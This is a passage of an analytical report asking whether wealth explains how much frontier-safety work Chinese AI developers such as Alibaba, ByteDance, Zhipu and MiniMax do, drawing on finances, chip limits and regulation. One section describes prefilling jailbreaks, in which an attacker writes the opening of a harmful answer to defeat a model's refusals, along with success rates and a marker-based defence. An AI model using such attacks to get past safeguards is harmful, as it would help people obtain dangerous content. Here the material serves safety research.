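# Do richer Chinese AI companies do more safety work? Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu compared with Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu

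## The claim that lack of money explains scarce safety work

Chinese AI developers publish less than the leading American labs about the severe risks of their most capable models, such as help with biological weapons, large-scale hacking or a loss of human control. One common explanation is that they cannot afford the work. China is a good place to check this because some of its developers are very rich and others have run at heavy losses, while all face the same government and the same American chip restrictions.

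Four of the main developers are large internet groups ("the giants") whose other businesses pay for their AI. Alibaba runs online marketplaces and a cloud-computing business, and makes the Qwen models. ByteDance owns TikTok and runs the Doubao chatbot. Tencent owns the messaging app WeChat and a large games business, and makes the Hunyuan models. Baidu runs a search engine and makes the Ernie models. Three others are startups funded by investors and AI sales. Moonshot makes the Kimi models. MiniMax sells language models and video generation. Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai abroad, grew out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. DeepSeek fits neither group, because a hedge fund financed it until it raised its first outside money in June 2026 (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*).

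SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, reviewed 857 models that these seven companies, DeepSeek and another startup, StepFun, released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It could match a published safety result to a specific model in 31 cases, or 3.6%, and only nine of those results were out by launch day, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The count is better evidence about disclosure than about testing, because the companies may have run tests and kept them private, and the 857 models presumably include many small variants that nobody would test in full.

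American companies also differ from one another in their safeguards. Nathan Labenz, a podcast host who spent two weeks in China in July 2026, argued in The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic raise the American average almost by themselves, and that without them much of the difference in safeguards between American and Chinese companies would disappear. An explanation therefore has to account for why no Chinese company does what those two do.

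### How a shortage of money would work

The argument that companies lack money for safety work starts from weak sales. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), field notes published by the Asia Society, an American policy institute, they found that Chinese customers pay for video generation, but text models and general assistants earn little in China, so the laboratories look abroad for growth.

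Competition keeps prices low. ByteDance at one point cut the price of its Doubao models by 63%, to as little as 2.6 yuan (about $0.35) per million tokens, the word fragments used for billing. OpenAI's GPT-5 cost an average of $5.63 per million, according to The Daily Star's *China’s slim AI budgets are self-reinforcing*. Popularity does not solve the problem. By July, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, were Chinese open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. But according to an interview in AI Proem's *Virtual Fireside*, several laboratories sell nearly the same thing and customers can switch at no cost, which pushes margins toward zero.

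Access to chips is another constraint. Engineers at the conference told Graylin and colleagues that Huawei's AI chips are roughly two generations behind the leading international ones. Laboratories still train their best models largely on Nvidia hardware that they reach through partners outside China, and they spend engineering time making models run on domestic chips. In late November 2026, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) still listed export controls among the reasons Chinese models might slip as much as nine months behind.

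A manager in this position has too few chips, too few engineers and little revenue, so a dangerous-capability evaluation (a test of whether a model can help with serious harm, such as a cyberattack) is easy to cut. The evaluation needs chips and engineers and brings in no customers. It also competes with the work researchers most want to do, since experiments take most of the computing budget at AI laboratories, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*.

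It is less clear how much the manager would save. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives a rough estimate for American companies. It adds the yearly budgets of two nonprofits that test models, METR (about $5 million) and Apollo Research (about $15 million), and rounds the total up to $25 million because companies pay higher salaries. Training a model of GPT-6's class would cost perhaps $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing would add a thousandth or less. The share would be larger at a small company, because the cost of a competent testing team does not fall in proportion to the model's budget. The estimate is therefore a weaker objection to the lack-of-money explanation for small companies than for large ones. If a startup trained a model for $250 million (a figure chosen only for illustration), the same team would add a tenth to the bill, enough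 for somebody to ask whether it was necessary.

### What laboratory staff said in Shanghai

Several people inside the Chinese laboratories told Graylin and colleagues that laboratories short of computing power are more likely to cut corners, particularly on testing and evaluation. They argued that if the United States really put safety first, it would let China have more computing power.

This testimony is first-hand, but it also serves the interests of the people who gave it. The visitors most often heard requests for Washington to take Chinese firms off its sanctions and export-control lists, and Alibaba and Tencent were lobbying against their own designations. Someone who wants chips has a reason to say that more chips would lead to more safety work. The speakers are anonymous, and Graylin and colleagues give no example of a test that a laboratory dropped because it lacked hardware. They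 also judge that the chip shortage is no longer a crisis and that the laboratories now manage it.

The same conversations support a quite different explanation. Chinese laboratories, Graylin and colleagues found, generally treat safety as a duty to comply with rules, and seldom as a research priority of their own. They do what the government requires and already find that burdensome. The danger that people might lose control of an AI system hardly figures in their plans. If this is right, more money would change little: a company with this attitude would meet the regulator's demands and spend the rest on better models. (The picture was moving, though. The field notes also describe developers joining safety workshops at the conference, and a marked change in thinking since the previous year.)

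Labenz came back with an impression that fits the money explanation better. Established companies such as Alibaba, its payments affiliate Ant Group, Tencent and perhaps ByteDance seemed to him more inclined to do safety work than the startups, which were mostly racing to catch up. One possible reason he gave was that big companies "have the luxury of paying for it". The Cognitive Revolution episode also includes other possible reasons: a big company has more to lose, wants to stay in the government's favor, and has had more time for its habits to mature. Labenz could not say which of these mattered most. He also named none of the people he met, so readers cannot trace his impression to particular companies.

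### What every public chatbot must pass

If companies treat safety as compliance, their safety work depends largely on what the rules require. China's Interim Measures for generative AI cover services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. Providers must file such services through the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). In practice, this includes any chatbot open to the public. Filings go through a provincial review, then a national one. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reported that by the end of 2025, 748 services had completed the national filing and local regulators had registered another 435 applications that run on models already filed.

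The tests follow the national standard *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. Developers must filter their training data and guard against 31 listed risks. They must also keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, covering every language and type of content the service offers, and update it at least once a month. The list of risks begins with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity and social stability. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and propaganda, examined sample questions that one of the bodies behind the standard had helped to write. Some check whether a model recognises that human rights advocacy can threaten state power.

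Zhipu and Alibaba both have to pass these tests. A startup cannot cut this cost, and the tests may occupy staff who would otherwise have tested for graver dangers. The rules also apply mainly to services. As Labenz understands it, regulators worry less about a company that publishes a model's weights, because they expect other businesses to build services on the weights and file those services with them. This leaves a gap in the rules where frontier risks are hardest to undo, since nobody outside China can recall published weights.

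### Frontier-safety work and content safety

A company can therefore have a large "safety" department and do almost nothing about severe risks. This is easy to miss because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", as noted in CSET's translation of an earlier draft of the standard, *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*. In Chinese policy, the word has more often meant public order than the control of advanced AI.

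Content safety is work to keep a model's output within legal and political limits. Frontier-safety work is research, testing and staffing aimed at preventing severe harm from the most capable models, through misuse or loss of control. Examples in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that tracks the field, include making a model unlearn dangerous knowledge, studying misuse in biology and chemistry, and testing models for a tendency to seek power. Alignment, which means making a model follow human intentions and stated limits, counts as frontier-safety work when the purpose is to keep a capable system under control, but not when it is to make a chatbot give the approved answer about Taiwan.

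Even a single test programme can shift from one kind of work to the other. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, launched a safety benchmark in April 2024 that included tests for "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity". Jeffrey Ding noted in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* that the benchmark's update for early 2025 reported only on hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up. Counting the benchmark as frontier-safety work in both years would miss this change.

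Three borderline cases often come up with the big companies. The first is a filter that blocks harmful prompts. Chinese chatbots often also have a separate monitor that deletes an answer while the user is still reading it. Such a filter is content safety when it screens for banned political content, and frontier-safety work when it screens for requests to make a nerve agent. Many filters do both, in which case only the part aimed at severe harm counts as frontier-safety work.

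Jailbreak tests, which use prompts that trick a model into ignoring its limits, need the same care. The method is much the same whatever the tester is after, so whether a test counts as frontier-safety work depends on the forbidden request. A paper counts if it measures how often a model gives instructions for making a pathogen, but not if it measures how often the model can be made to insult someone.

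A software-security laboratory may employ hundreds of skilled people to look for flaws in the company's apps and cloud servers. This work protects customers but has little to do with a model's capabilities. The same people are doing frontier-safety work if they test whether a model can carry out an attack by itself, or whether an AI agent stays within the permissions its user gave it.

### Money as sufficient, money as necessary

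"They lack the money" can mean two things, and evidence that refutes one may not refute the other. In what follows, *R* stands for "the company has ample money" and *S* for "the company does substantial frontier-safety work".

On the strong reading, money is sufficient, so a company that can pay for safety work will do it. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu should then all do much more than the three startups. A giant that had ample money for years and did little would count against this reading. There is already a case against it outside China. Elon Musk's xAI is well funded, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave it and two other companies failing grades.

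On the weaker reading, a company needs money to do serious safety work, but having money doesn't guarantee that it will do any. A rich company that does little safety work is therefore consistent with this reading. The evidence against it would be a startup that did serious frontier-safety work while still short of money, for example by delaying a release to test the model.

People who make the claim usually mean that poor companies are more likely to cut corners. That is a tendency, so one exception does not refute it, and seven companies are too few to measure it well. Even if all four giants did more safety work than the three startups, that would not show that money was the reason, because the giants also have more to lose.

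A shortage of chips may limit large safety experiments even at rich Chinese companies, because money does not free them from export controls. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* points out that Alibaba, ByteDance and Baidu still rely mainly on Nvidia. But some safety work takes hardly any computing power, such as writing a safety framework (a published policy that sets out which capabilities would trigger which safeguards) or hiring a few people to think about biological weapons. A chip shortage is a poor excuse for a rich company that does neither.

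The most useful evidence probably comes from comparing a company's safety work before and after its finances change, because its founders, its regulators and much of its culture stay the same. The startups allow this comparison. By Jiang's figures, investors valued MiniMax at about $18 billion, Moonshot at $30 billion and Zhipu at $95 billion by June 2026. A high valuation doesn't itself provide cash, but it makes cash much easier to raise. If a lack of money was limiting these companies' safety work, that work should have begun to grow once they had more.

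## How much money and computing power each company has

The four large companies could always afford a safety team. In 2024 Baidu, the smallest of them, spent about $3 billion on research and development, roughly ten times as much as Zhipu and sixteen times as much as MiniMax. Zhipu had less than a year of cash when it listed its shares in January 2026, but by the end of July all three startups had enough cash for several years.

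Figures below are in millions of US dollars, and a dash means no figure. Most of the figures for Zhipu (registered as Z.AI Co., Ltd.) and MiniMax come from each company's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) and MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Zhipu's yearly losses are from a Reuters report by Mo, Pan and Chen, and its 2025 revenue is from China Daily (2026). ByteDance and Moonshot are private and publish no accounts, so their figures are estimates or statements to the press, marked "est."

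| Company | Period | Revenue | Profit or loss | Research spending | Capital spending | Cash and liquid investments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 2024 | 155,000 (est.) | 33,000 (est.) | – | 11,000 (est.) | – |
| Alibaba | Year to March 2025 | 137,300 | 17,400 | 7,900 | 11,800 | 82,300 |
| Tencent | 2024 | 91,900 | 27,000 | 9,800 | 10,700 | 10,700 after debt |
| Baidu | 2024 | 18,200 | 3,300 | 3,000 | 1,100 | 19,100 |
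| Zhipu | 2024 | 43 | −410 | 305 | – | – |
| Zhipu | 2025 | 105 | −680 | – | – | 400 |
| Zhipu | First half of 2026 | 142 | −310 | 317 | 58 | 670 |
| MiniMax | 2024 | 31 | −465 | 189 | – | – |
| MiniMax | 2025 | 79 | −1,872 | – | – | 1,050 |
| MiniMax | First half of 2026 | 117 | −358 | 297 | 76 (est.) | 1,323 |
| Moonshot | End of 2025 | – | – | – | – | 1,400 (est.) |

Capital spending understates how much computing power the startups use, because they rent most of it and record the rent as research spending or as a cost of sales. MiniMax more than doubled its research spending in the first half of 2026, mainly because it paid more for cloud services to train models.

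Headcounts are hard to compare because nearly all employees at Z.AI and MiniMax work on AI products in some way, while the larger companies' totals include people who run warehouses, games and advertising sales. Z.AI had 981 permanent employees at the end of June 2026 and MiniMax had 568. Alibaba had about 124,000 employees in March 2025, Tencent had about 111,000 at the end of 2024 and Baidu had about 36,000.

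### Free cash flow at the giants

Free cash flow, the money left after a company pays for its operations and investments, has shrunk at Alibaba and Baidu. Alibaba's fell from 156 billion yuan in the year to March 2024 to 74 billion the following year, mostly because the company was building data centres. It then turned negative, with outflows of about 19 billion yuan in the quarter to June 2025 and 22 billion in the quarter to September. AI spending was only part of the reason, since Alibaba was also heavily subsidising fast home delivery to win customers.

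Baidu's free cash flow fell from about 25 billion yuan in 2023 to 13 billion in 2024 and was negative in the first half of 2025, when its advertising sales were also weak. Tencent's free cash flow fell only from 167 billion to 155 billion yuan in 2024, even though its capital spending more than tripled, from 24 billion to 77 billion. ByteDance doesn't publish comparable figures, but press reports at the end of 2025 put its capital budget for 2026 at about 160 billion yuan, or $23 billion.

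Spending on data centres might well put managers at Alibaba or Baidu under pressure to cut costs, but a safety team costs very little by comparison. Astral Codex Ten estimates that a competent testing team would cost $25 million a year at American salaries, which is about 0.3% of Alibaba's yearly research spending and 0.8% of Baidu's.

### How long the startups' cash would have lasted

The startups' headline losses overstate how fast they were using up money. MiniMax reported a loss of $1.87 billion for 2025, but its adjusted loss was only $251 million. Most of the difference was an accounting charge on preferred shares that investors held before the listing. Accounting rules treated these shares as debt because the company might have had to buy them back. As MiniMax became more valuable, the debt grew on paper, but no cash left the company. Zhipu's 2025 loss was 4.72 billion yuan, or 3.18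 billion after adjustment, according to Mo and colleagues.

Dividing each company's cash and liquid investments by its adjusted monthly loss shows roughly how long it could have kept operating without raising more money. The first column uses the 2025 loss rate for Zhipu and MiniMax, and the other two columns use the rate from the first half of 2026.

| Months of cash | End of 2025, just before Zhipu and MiniMax listed | End of June 2026 | After the fundraising of July 2026 |
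|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | 10 | 14 | 97 |
| MiniMax | 50 | 27 | 69 |
| Moonshot (est.) | 29 | 64 | 136 |

Zhipu was the one in financial trouble, with about 2.7 billion yuan at the end of 2025 and losses of 265 million yuan a month. It listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, but the monthly loss rose to 327 million yuan, so the listing extended its funding by only a few months. Its bank loans also more than tripled in six months, to 2.2 billion yuan. On 13 July it sold new shares for HK$31.4 billion (about $4 billion), roughly six times all the money it had held two weeks earlier.

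Before it listed on 9 January, MiniMax had enough cash to last over four years at its 2025 rate of loss. At the faster rate of early 2026, the same money would have lasted 21 months, which is still comfortable for a startup. In mid-July MiniMax raised another HK$15.9 billion (about $2 billion) after costs. About two fifths of that came from convertible bonds due in 2027, which the company must repay if holders don't swap them for shares. MiniMax's cash would last 69 months with the bond money and 52 months without it.

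Moonshot's figures in the table are much less certain. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, told staff at the end of 2025 that the company held more than 10 billion yuan, about $1.4 billion. It then raised over $2 billion in May 2026, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). It raised another $3.5 billion in July, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026). The valuation in that title is in Singapore dollars and equals US$35 billion. Moonshot's losses are unknown, so the table uses MiniMax's rate of loss for the first half of 2026, about $49 million a month. At three times that rate, Moonshot would have had ten months of cash at the end of 2025 and about 41 months after July.

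These figures are probably somewhat generous, because adjusted losses leave out some of the cash a company pays. Zhipu's prepayments, mostly for computing services, rose from 116 million yuan to 1.24 billion during the first half of 2026. Still, even if Zhipu's monthly loss doubled, the July money would last about four years.

MiniMax had therefore stopped being cash-strapped by the end of 2025, Moonshot had probably done so by May 2026, and Zhipu did so on 13 July 2026. Mid-July 2026 is the best single date to use for all three, and they had less money for any safety work they began well before then.

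The startups still have far less money than the giants. Zhipu had around $4.7 billion after its share sale, while Alibaba had $82 billion in March 2025. The startups also keep needing more money. LatePost's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO* (2026), which broke the news that Moonshot had filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing, points out that a model company's costs rise with its sales because each new customer uses computing power. Even before the listing, Moonshot was seeking another round at a valuation of $50 billion, up from about $4.3 billion at the end of 2025.

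### What a safety team would have cost them

The $25 million testing team would cost about 4% of either Zhipu's or MiniMax's current annual research spending. In 2024 it would have cost 13% of MiniMax's research spending, a large sum for a company with $31 million of revenue.

It is fairer to estimate the cost of a smaller team at Chinese salaries. Zhipu paid its staff 482 million yuan in the first half of 2026, including shares, or nearly 1 million yuan per person per year. Twenty safety researchers at that average would cost about 20 million yuan a year, or half a percent of the company's research spending. Even at the end of 2025, when Zhipu had ten months of cash left, a year's pay for those twenty researchers would have equalled a little over two days of the company's losses.

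So lack of cash explains very little of why a startup didn't have even a small safety team, though it may explain why it didn't have a large one. People may have been harder to spare than money, since twenty researchers would be 2% of Zhipu's staff and 3.5% of MiniMax's, and both companies were trying to release a new flagship model every few months.

### The price war and the rise in prices

A price war contributed to the losses of 2024 and 2025. In May 2024 DeepSeek released a model priced at 2 yuan per million tokens of output. Within about three weeks, ByteDance set the input price of its main Doubao model at 0.8 yuan per million tokens, Alibaba cut the input price of one Qwen model by 97%, to 0.5 yuan, and Baidu and Tencent made some of their smaller models free. Zhipu also cut its prices.

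A large company could afford to sell tokens cheaply, since developers who came for them might stay and pay for storage and other cloud services. A startup had little else to sell. In the first half of 2025, Z.AI earned 29.1 million yuan from cloud access to its models and spent slightly more than that providing it, before paying for any research. All of its gross profit, about 95 million yuan, came from models installed on customers' own systems. That profit covered only 6% of its research spending.

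The average price of output from Chinese models then rose 80%, from about 12.2 yuan per million tokens in the first quarter of 2025 to 21.9 yuan in the second quarter of 2026, according to *不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全* (吕, 2026), an article in the financial newspaper Yicai. In August 2026 DeepSeek raised the peak-hour output price of its V4-Pro model from 6 yuan to 27. Moonshot charged 100 yuan for output from Kimi K3, several times the price of its predecessor. Meanwhile, American companies cut prices, which 吕 attributes to competition from the Chinese models. In August OpenAI cut the price of one of its smaller models by about 80%.

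By the time of its August accounts, Zhipu's average price had roughly doubled since the start of the year. The cheapest subscription to its coding service cost 20 yuan a month at launch in September 2025 and 118 yuan by the end of July 2026. TMTPost's *更强的GLM-5.3，为什么没有刷屏？* attributes this to a shortage of computing power. An AI agent working through a long programming job can use hundreds of thousands of tokens, and Zhipu did not have enough chips to keep selling them cheaply.

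The price war is not over. Ordinary models remain cheap, though the best ones have become more expensive. The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* still described Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot as cutting prices, and Zhipu itself released a small model, GLM-5.3-Flash, at a tenth of the price of GLM-5.2. Part of the rise in the average price presumably reflects newer and larger models, so a customer who stayed with an old model may not have paid more.

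Higher prices helped, but they did not make the startups self-supporting, and it was investors' money that ended the squeeze. Zhipu kept 24.6% of its cloud revenue after direct costs in the first half of 2026. Its total gross profit of 252 million yuan covered about an eighth of its research spending, and MiniMax's covered 7%. Sales were growing fast. LatePost reports that by August Zhipu's revenue had reached an annual rate of $1.6 billion and MiniMax's more than $800 million. Neither company has explained exactly how it calculates those rates, and one good month can inflate them.

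### Why cash does not buy enough chips

The United States has barred the sale of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2025 it also put Zhipu on its Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to send the company American technology. *Moonshot's $5bn Hong Kong IPO and the gap in export controls* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Western banks are nonetheless helping to arrange Moonshot's listing. They include Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank, according to China Money Network. A Chinese startup can therefore raise billions of dollars with American help but still be unable to import the most powerful AI chips.

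The supply of AI chips also limits Tencent, even though it has the money to buy more. Its capital spending fell by about 25% in the third quarter of 2025, to 13 billion yuan, and its executives told investors that chip supply was holding spending below plan.

The startups' shortage of computing power became acute in 2026, just as their finances improved. Demand for Zhipu's computing power had exceeded supply since February, according to CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026). In July, Moonshot raised $3.5 billion and released Kimi K3, but it had too few chips to meet demand. It temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers that month so that existing customers could keep using the service.

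Companies get around the limit partly by renting chips through partners abroad. According to Graylin and colleagues, these are Blackwell-class chips, Nvidia's advanced generation. Export controls are harder to apply to this practice because a company that rents a chip in another country never imports it. Renting is still risky. ChinaTechNews reported that a White House official accused Moonshot of training K3 on restricted Nvidia chips, and a rental contract can end when a government changes its rules. Z.AI lists its dependence on outside suppliers of computing power among its main business risks.

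The other route is to use Chinese chips. One practitioner in Shanghai described Huawei's as "less than H100", referring to a 2022 Nvidia chip. Huawei compensates by connecting up to 8,192 of its newest chips in one system. Graylin and colleagues think this works tolerably well for training but much less well for producing each answer cheaply. Zhipu is more optimistic in its accounts. It runs its models for customers on more than 100,000 Chinese chips and says the cost per token for programming work is now close to that of mainstream imported chips. Achieving this took a good deal of engineering because the Chinese chips are short of memory.

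Moonshot may also rely on other companies' chips. China Money Network reports that Moonshot has been discussing revenue-sharing deals with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which would run Kimi on their own hardware.

The shortage of chips probably limits safety testing less than the Shanghai interviews suggest, at least for basic tests. A dangerous-capability evaluation runs a finished model, and Chinese chips can do that. Before releasing GLM-5.3-Flash, Zhipu offered it anonymously on two public platforms, where it processed more than 62 trillion tokens in six days. If a thorough set of tests took 10 billion tokens (a guess, for illustration), running them at that rate would take the chips away from customers for about a minute and a half, or a quarter of an hour if the model needed ten times as much computing power.

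Alignment experiments that retrain a large model many times compete directly with the next release for scarce training hardware, so the complaint about chips is much more convincing for this kind of research.

### Alibaba's and Tencent's stakes in the startups

Alibaba and Tencent have both invested in Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu. Alibaba bought about 36% of Moonshot for roughly $800 million in the year to March 2024, according to its annual report, though later funding rounds will have reduced its share. Tencent invested in Moonshot later that year. Alibaba also led a $600 million funding round for MiniMax in March 2024, and Tencent is a smaller shareholder in MiniMax. Alibaba, its affiliate Ant Group and Tencent all invested in Zhipu in 2023.

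Because of these holdings, the two groups of companies are less separate than a comparison between them implies. The holdings have also become valuable. Moonshot was valued at $35 billion in July 2026, which made every 10% of the company worth $3.5 billion, more than four times what Alibaba had paid for its whole original stake.

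## ByteDance: a new alignment department in October 2026

ByteDance made an estimated $33 billion of profit in 2024, yet its AI laboratory, Seed, had no separate department for alignment and severe risks until October 2026. The announcement that month was partly a reorganisation of existing staff, but ten vacancies, a promise of computing power and an explicit task of preventing risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons or hazards appear to be new.

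The news came out through an internal email, which The Paper, a state-backed newspaper, reported on 13 October and TechNode's *ByteDance’s Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026) summarised in English. Yan Lin leads the department, called Model-Alignment & Preparedness, and reports to Wu Yonghui, the head of Seed. Its first staff come from Seed's Responsible AI team and partly from its Chat team. They are to write specifications for how models should behave, build safety evaluations and protective systems, train models for alignment, and monitor risks. Two of the stated aims are clearly frontier-safety work: preventing CBRN risks, and keeping AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, within what their users have authorised.

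The next day Seed advertised ten research posts in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California. *字节跳动Seed成立AGI安全新部门，全球招募10位研究员* (2026), a report on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, gives more detail on the planned work. The researchers will look for better safety methods at every stage of training, from the first training on large amounts of text to fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They will also have models automatically attack and defend against one another. To handle unforeseen risks, the department plans to develop systems that detect, block and trace harmful behaviour, and training methods that carry over to unfamiliar situations.

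According to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026), Seed promised the team computing capacity and research resources comparable to those of its frontier-model teams. 凤凰网's report mentions only matching resources and support, and neither report gives a figure. The promise could mean that each safety researcher gets as many chips as a researcher who builds models, which would take few chips for a small department. It could also mean that the whole department gets as many chips as a model-building team, which would be a large commitment because advanced chips are scarce even for ByteDance. Outsiders cannot check whether the department receives either amount.

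### What ByteDance added and what it moved

Seed already had a team for safety research. The laboratory's website listed Responsible AI as one of eight teams, alongside those for language models, vision and robotics. ByteDance had advertised for researchers to join the team, where they would work on making AI more reliable, safe and trustworthy and help with safety and ethics in the company's products.

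The team's web page, ByteDance Seed's *Responsible AI*, most prominently featured PaSa, an AI agent that searches for academic papers. The three papers ByteDance selected for the page, dated May 2025 to May 2026, are about PaSa, the memory of AI agents, and how language models retrieve what they have learned. None is about alignment or dangerous capabilities, though the selection may not represent all of the team's work.

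ByteDance also used the phrase more broadly. In *Bytedance's Responsible AI*, an account from the company's Toutiao AI Lab, Li applied it to content security, data security, privacy and the workings of recommendation feeds. These concerns matter for the owner of TikTok but have little to do with severe risks from advanced models.

TechNode reported that Seed, in a restructuring, created a group called Product Posttrain-Chat to handle consumer dialogue models. The Chat staff who moved probably came from this group. They would know how to shape a model's behaviour through training, which alignment work needs, though much of their safety experience may concern what a chatbot is allowed to say.

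ByteDance has not said how many people it transferred, so the ten posts are the only increase outsiders can measure. If each post cost $1 million a year (a guess, for illustration), all ten would cost less per year than the company's average profit over three hours in 2024.

### The claim to be first in China

The Paper reported that no other frontier AI laboratory in China had a standalone safety and alignment department. The claim seems to come from ByteDance itself, since 证券时报, a financial newspaper, attributes it to the company in *字节跳动设立大模型安全与对齐部门 聚焦Agent安全与前沿风险*. Other Chinese model developers have mostly handled safety as part of company-wide compliance, as 杨 (2026) also reported in *字节跳动Seed成立安全与对齐部门，聚焦智能体安全与前沿风险*.

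This is a fairly narrow claim about how companies are organised. A company can test its models for dangerous capabilities without a separate department. Zhipu had already staged the release of GLM-5.3 by 10 September, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*. Seed's own structure before October also differed slightly from the one it attributes to its rivals, because the Responsible AI team was already part of the laboratory.

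The structure can still matter because people inside the laboratory can change how it trains the model, whereas a compliance office works mainly from the regulator's list of risks and may see a model only when it is nearly finished. But Wu is responsible for making Seed's models more capable as well as safer. Press accounts of the email don't cover whether Yan can delay a release, or whether ByteDance would hold a model back at any particular level of capability.

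No rival seems to have announced an equivalent department by early December 2026, and ByteDance seems to have announced nothing further about its own. Outsiders therefore don't know who has taken the ten posts, or whether the independent testers Seed promised to work with have examined any of its models.

### The data and safety department

In August 2026, TechNode reported that ByteDance had formed a department for AI data and safety. It is separate from the alignment department, but their similar names make them easy to confuse.

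| | Model-Alignment & Preparedness | Data and safety department |
|---|---|---|
| Head | Yan Lin | Wang Yinglei, who earlier oversaw platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok |
| Place in the company | Inside Seed | At the top level, beside Seed |
| Origin | Responsible AI team and some Chat staff | A global data team that began in 2023 |
| Main work | Model specifications, safety evaluations, alignment training, monitoring | Finding, generating, cleaning and checking training data |

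The data and safety department ranks higher but probably does much less frontier-safety work. A developer can reduce some severe risks through its choice of training data, for example by leaving out texts that would teach a model how to make a pathogen more dangerous. But TechNode describes only general standards and quality checks, not this kind of filtering.

One job advertisement gives some idea of what the department's safety work may involve. ByteDance was looking for someone to lead safety evaluation in its Seed Global Data Team, apparently the department's forerunner. The person would follow new safety research, look for gaps in existing tests and design better ones. ByteDance warned applicants that they might have to look at material involving hate speech, self-harm, violence and child safety, but did not mention weapons or hacking. The list only gives examples of upsetting material,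 so it does not prove that the team ignores severe risks, but it fits content safety much better than work on those risks.

### A Seed paper on stopping harmful answers midway

Seed published alignment research before it had an alignment department. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell et al., 2025) studies why a model that refuses a dangerous request will often comply if someone else writes the beginning of its answer. Three of the five authors worked at Seed, and researchers at American universities took part.

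Developers mostly train models to refuse at the start of a reply. An attacker can get around this by "prefilling", or supplying the opening of a harmful answer for the model to continue. On one standard set of harmful requests, a 25-token opening cut the refusal rate from nearly 100% to below 10%.

To test longer openings, the researchers needed long harmful answers, which aligned models rarely write. They fine-tuned one of OpenAI's GPT models to give harmful answers, and its answers averaged more than 3,500 tokens. They then gave the first part of each answer to the models under test and checked whether those models would refuse to continue. Refusals fell close to zero as the openings grew longer. Even Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model with comparatively strong protection, refused less than a quarter of the time after a 100-token opening.

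The remedy uses the hidden markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply. Because models learn to refuse right after such a marker, inserting it again mid-reply often makes the model reconsider. In one version, the software copies the unfinished reply about every 100 tokens, adds the marker to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software stops the reply; otherwise it discards the copy and the original reply continues.

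In the other version, a simple statistical classifier reads the model's internal activity at the inserted marker and judges whether the reply has become harmful, without waiting for the model to write anything. Zhang and colleagues trained the classifier on 30,000 conversations, a third of them harmful. It was right more than 99.5% of the time on conversations not used in training. The same kind of classifier did considerably worse when it read the activity at the last ordinary word of the reply, so the markers seem to bring out information that the model already represents internally.

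The method worked well in tests. After 500 tokens of harmful text, Google's Gemma 2 refused at most 1.3% of the time on any of four sets of requests. A version that other researchers had retrained to refuse mid-reply did so 47% to 61% of the time. With the classifier, the refusal rate was close to 100%, and harmless requests were rarely blocked. The classifier also cut the average success rate of jailbreak prompts from over 50% to below 3%.

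Research like this needs little computing power. Several of the models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the method leaves the model unchanged. A chip shortage would hardly have stopped Seed from doing much more of it.

The paper is only partly relevant to severe risks. Its requests come from general collections of harmful questions, so the tests measure whether a model refuses, not how much it could help someone build a weapon. The models Zhang and colleagues tested include American ones and Alibaba's Qwen, but none of Seed's.

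A few months later, outside researchers found the same weakness in a Seed model. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 models and tried attacks that write the start of the model's answer. With these attacks, the success rate against Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct, whose weights Seed has published, rose from 0.6% to 96.5%. The method from Seed's paper might have stopped many of these answers, but it runs alongside the model, so anyone who downloads the weights can leave it out.

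Of the papers on the Responsible AI page, the closest to safety is an October 2025 study of "function tokens", which are punctuation marks, articles, prepositions and other small words. It proposes that these tokens steer a language model by activating the internal features most useful for predicting what comes next. The researchers mapped which tokens activate which features, and found that a small number of function tokens activate most of them. They also found that predicting the content word that follows a function token dominates training. The paper presents this as basic research on memory, though understanding how models retrieve knowledge might eventually help engineers find and remove dangerous knowledge.

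### What Seed measured in its main model

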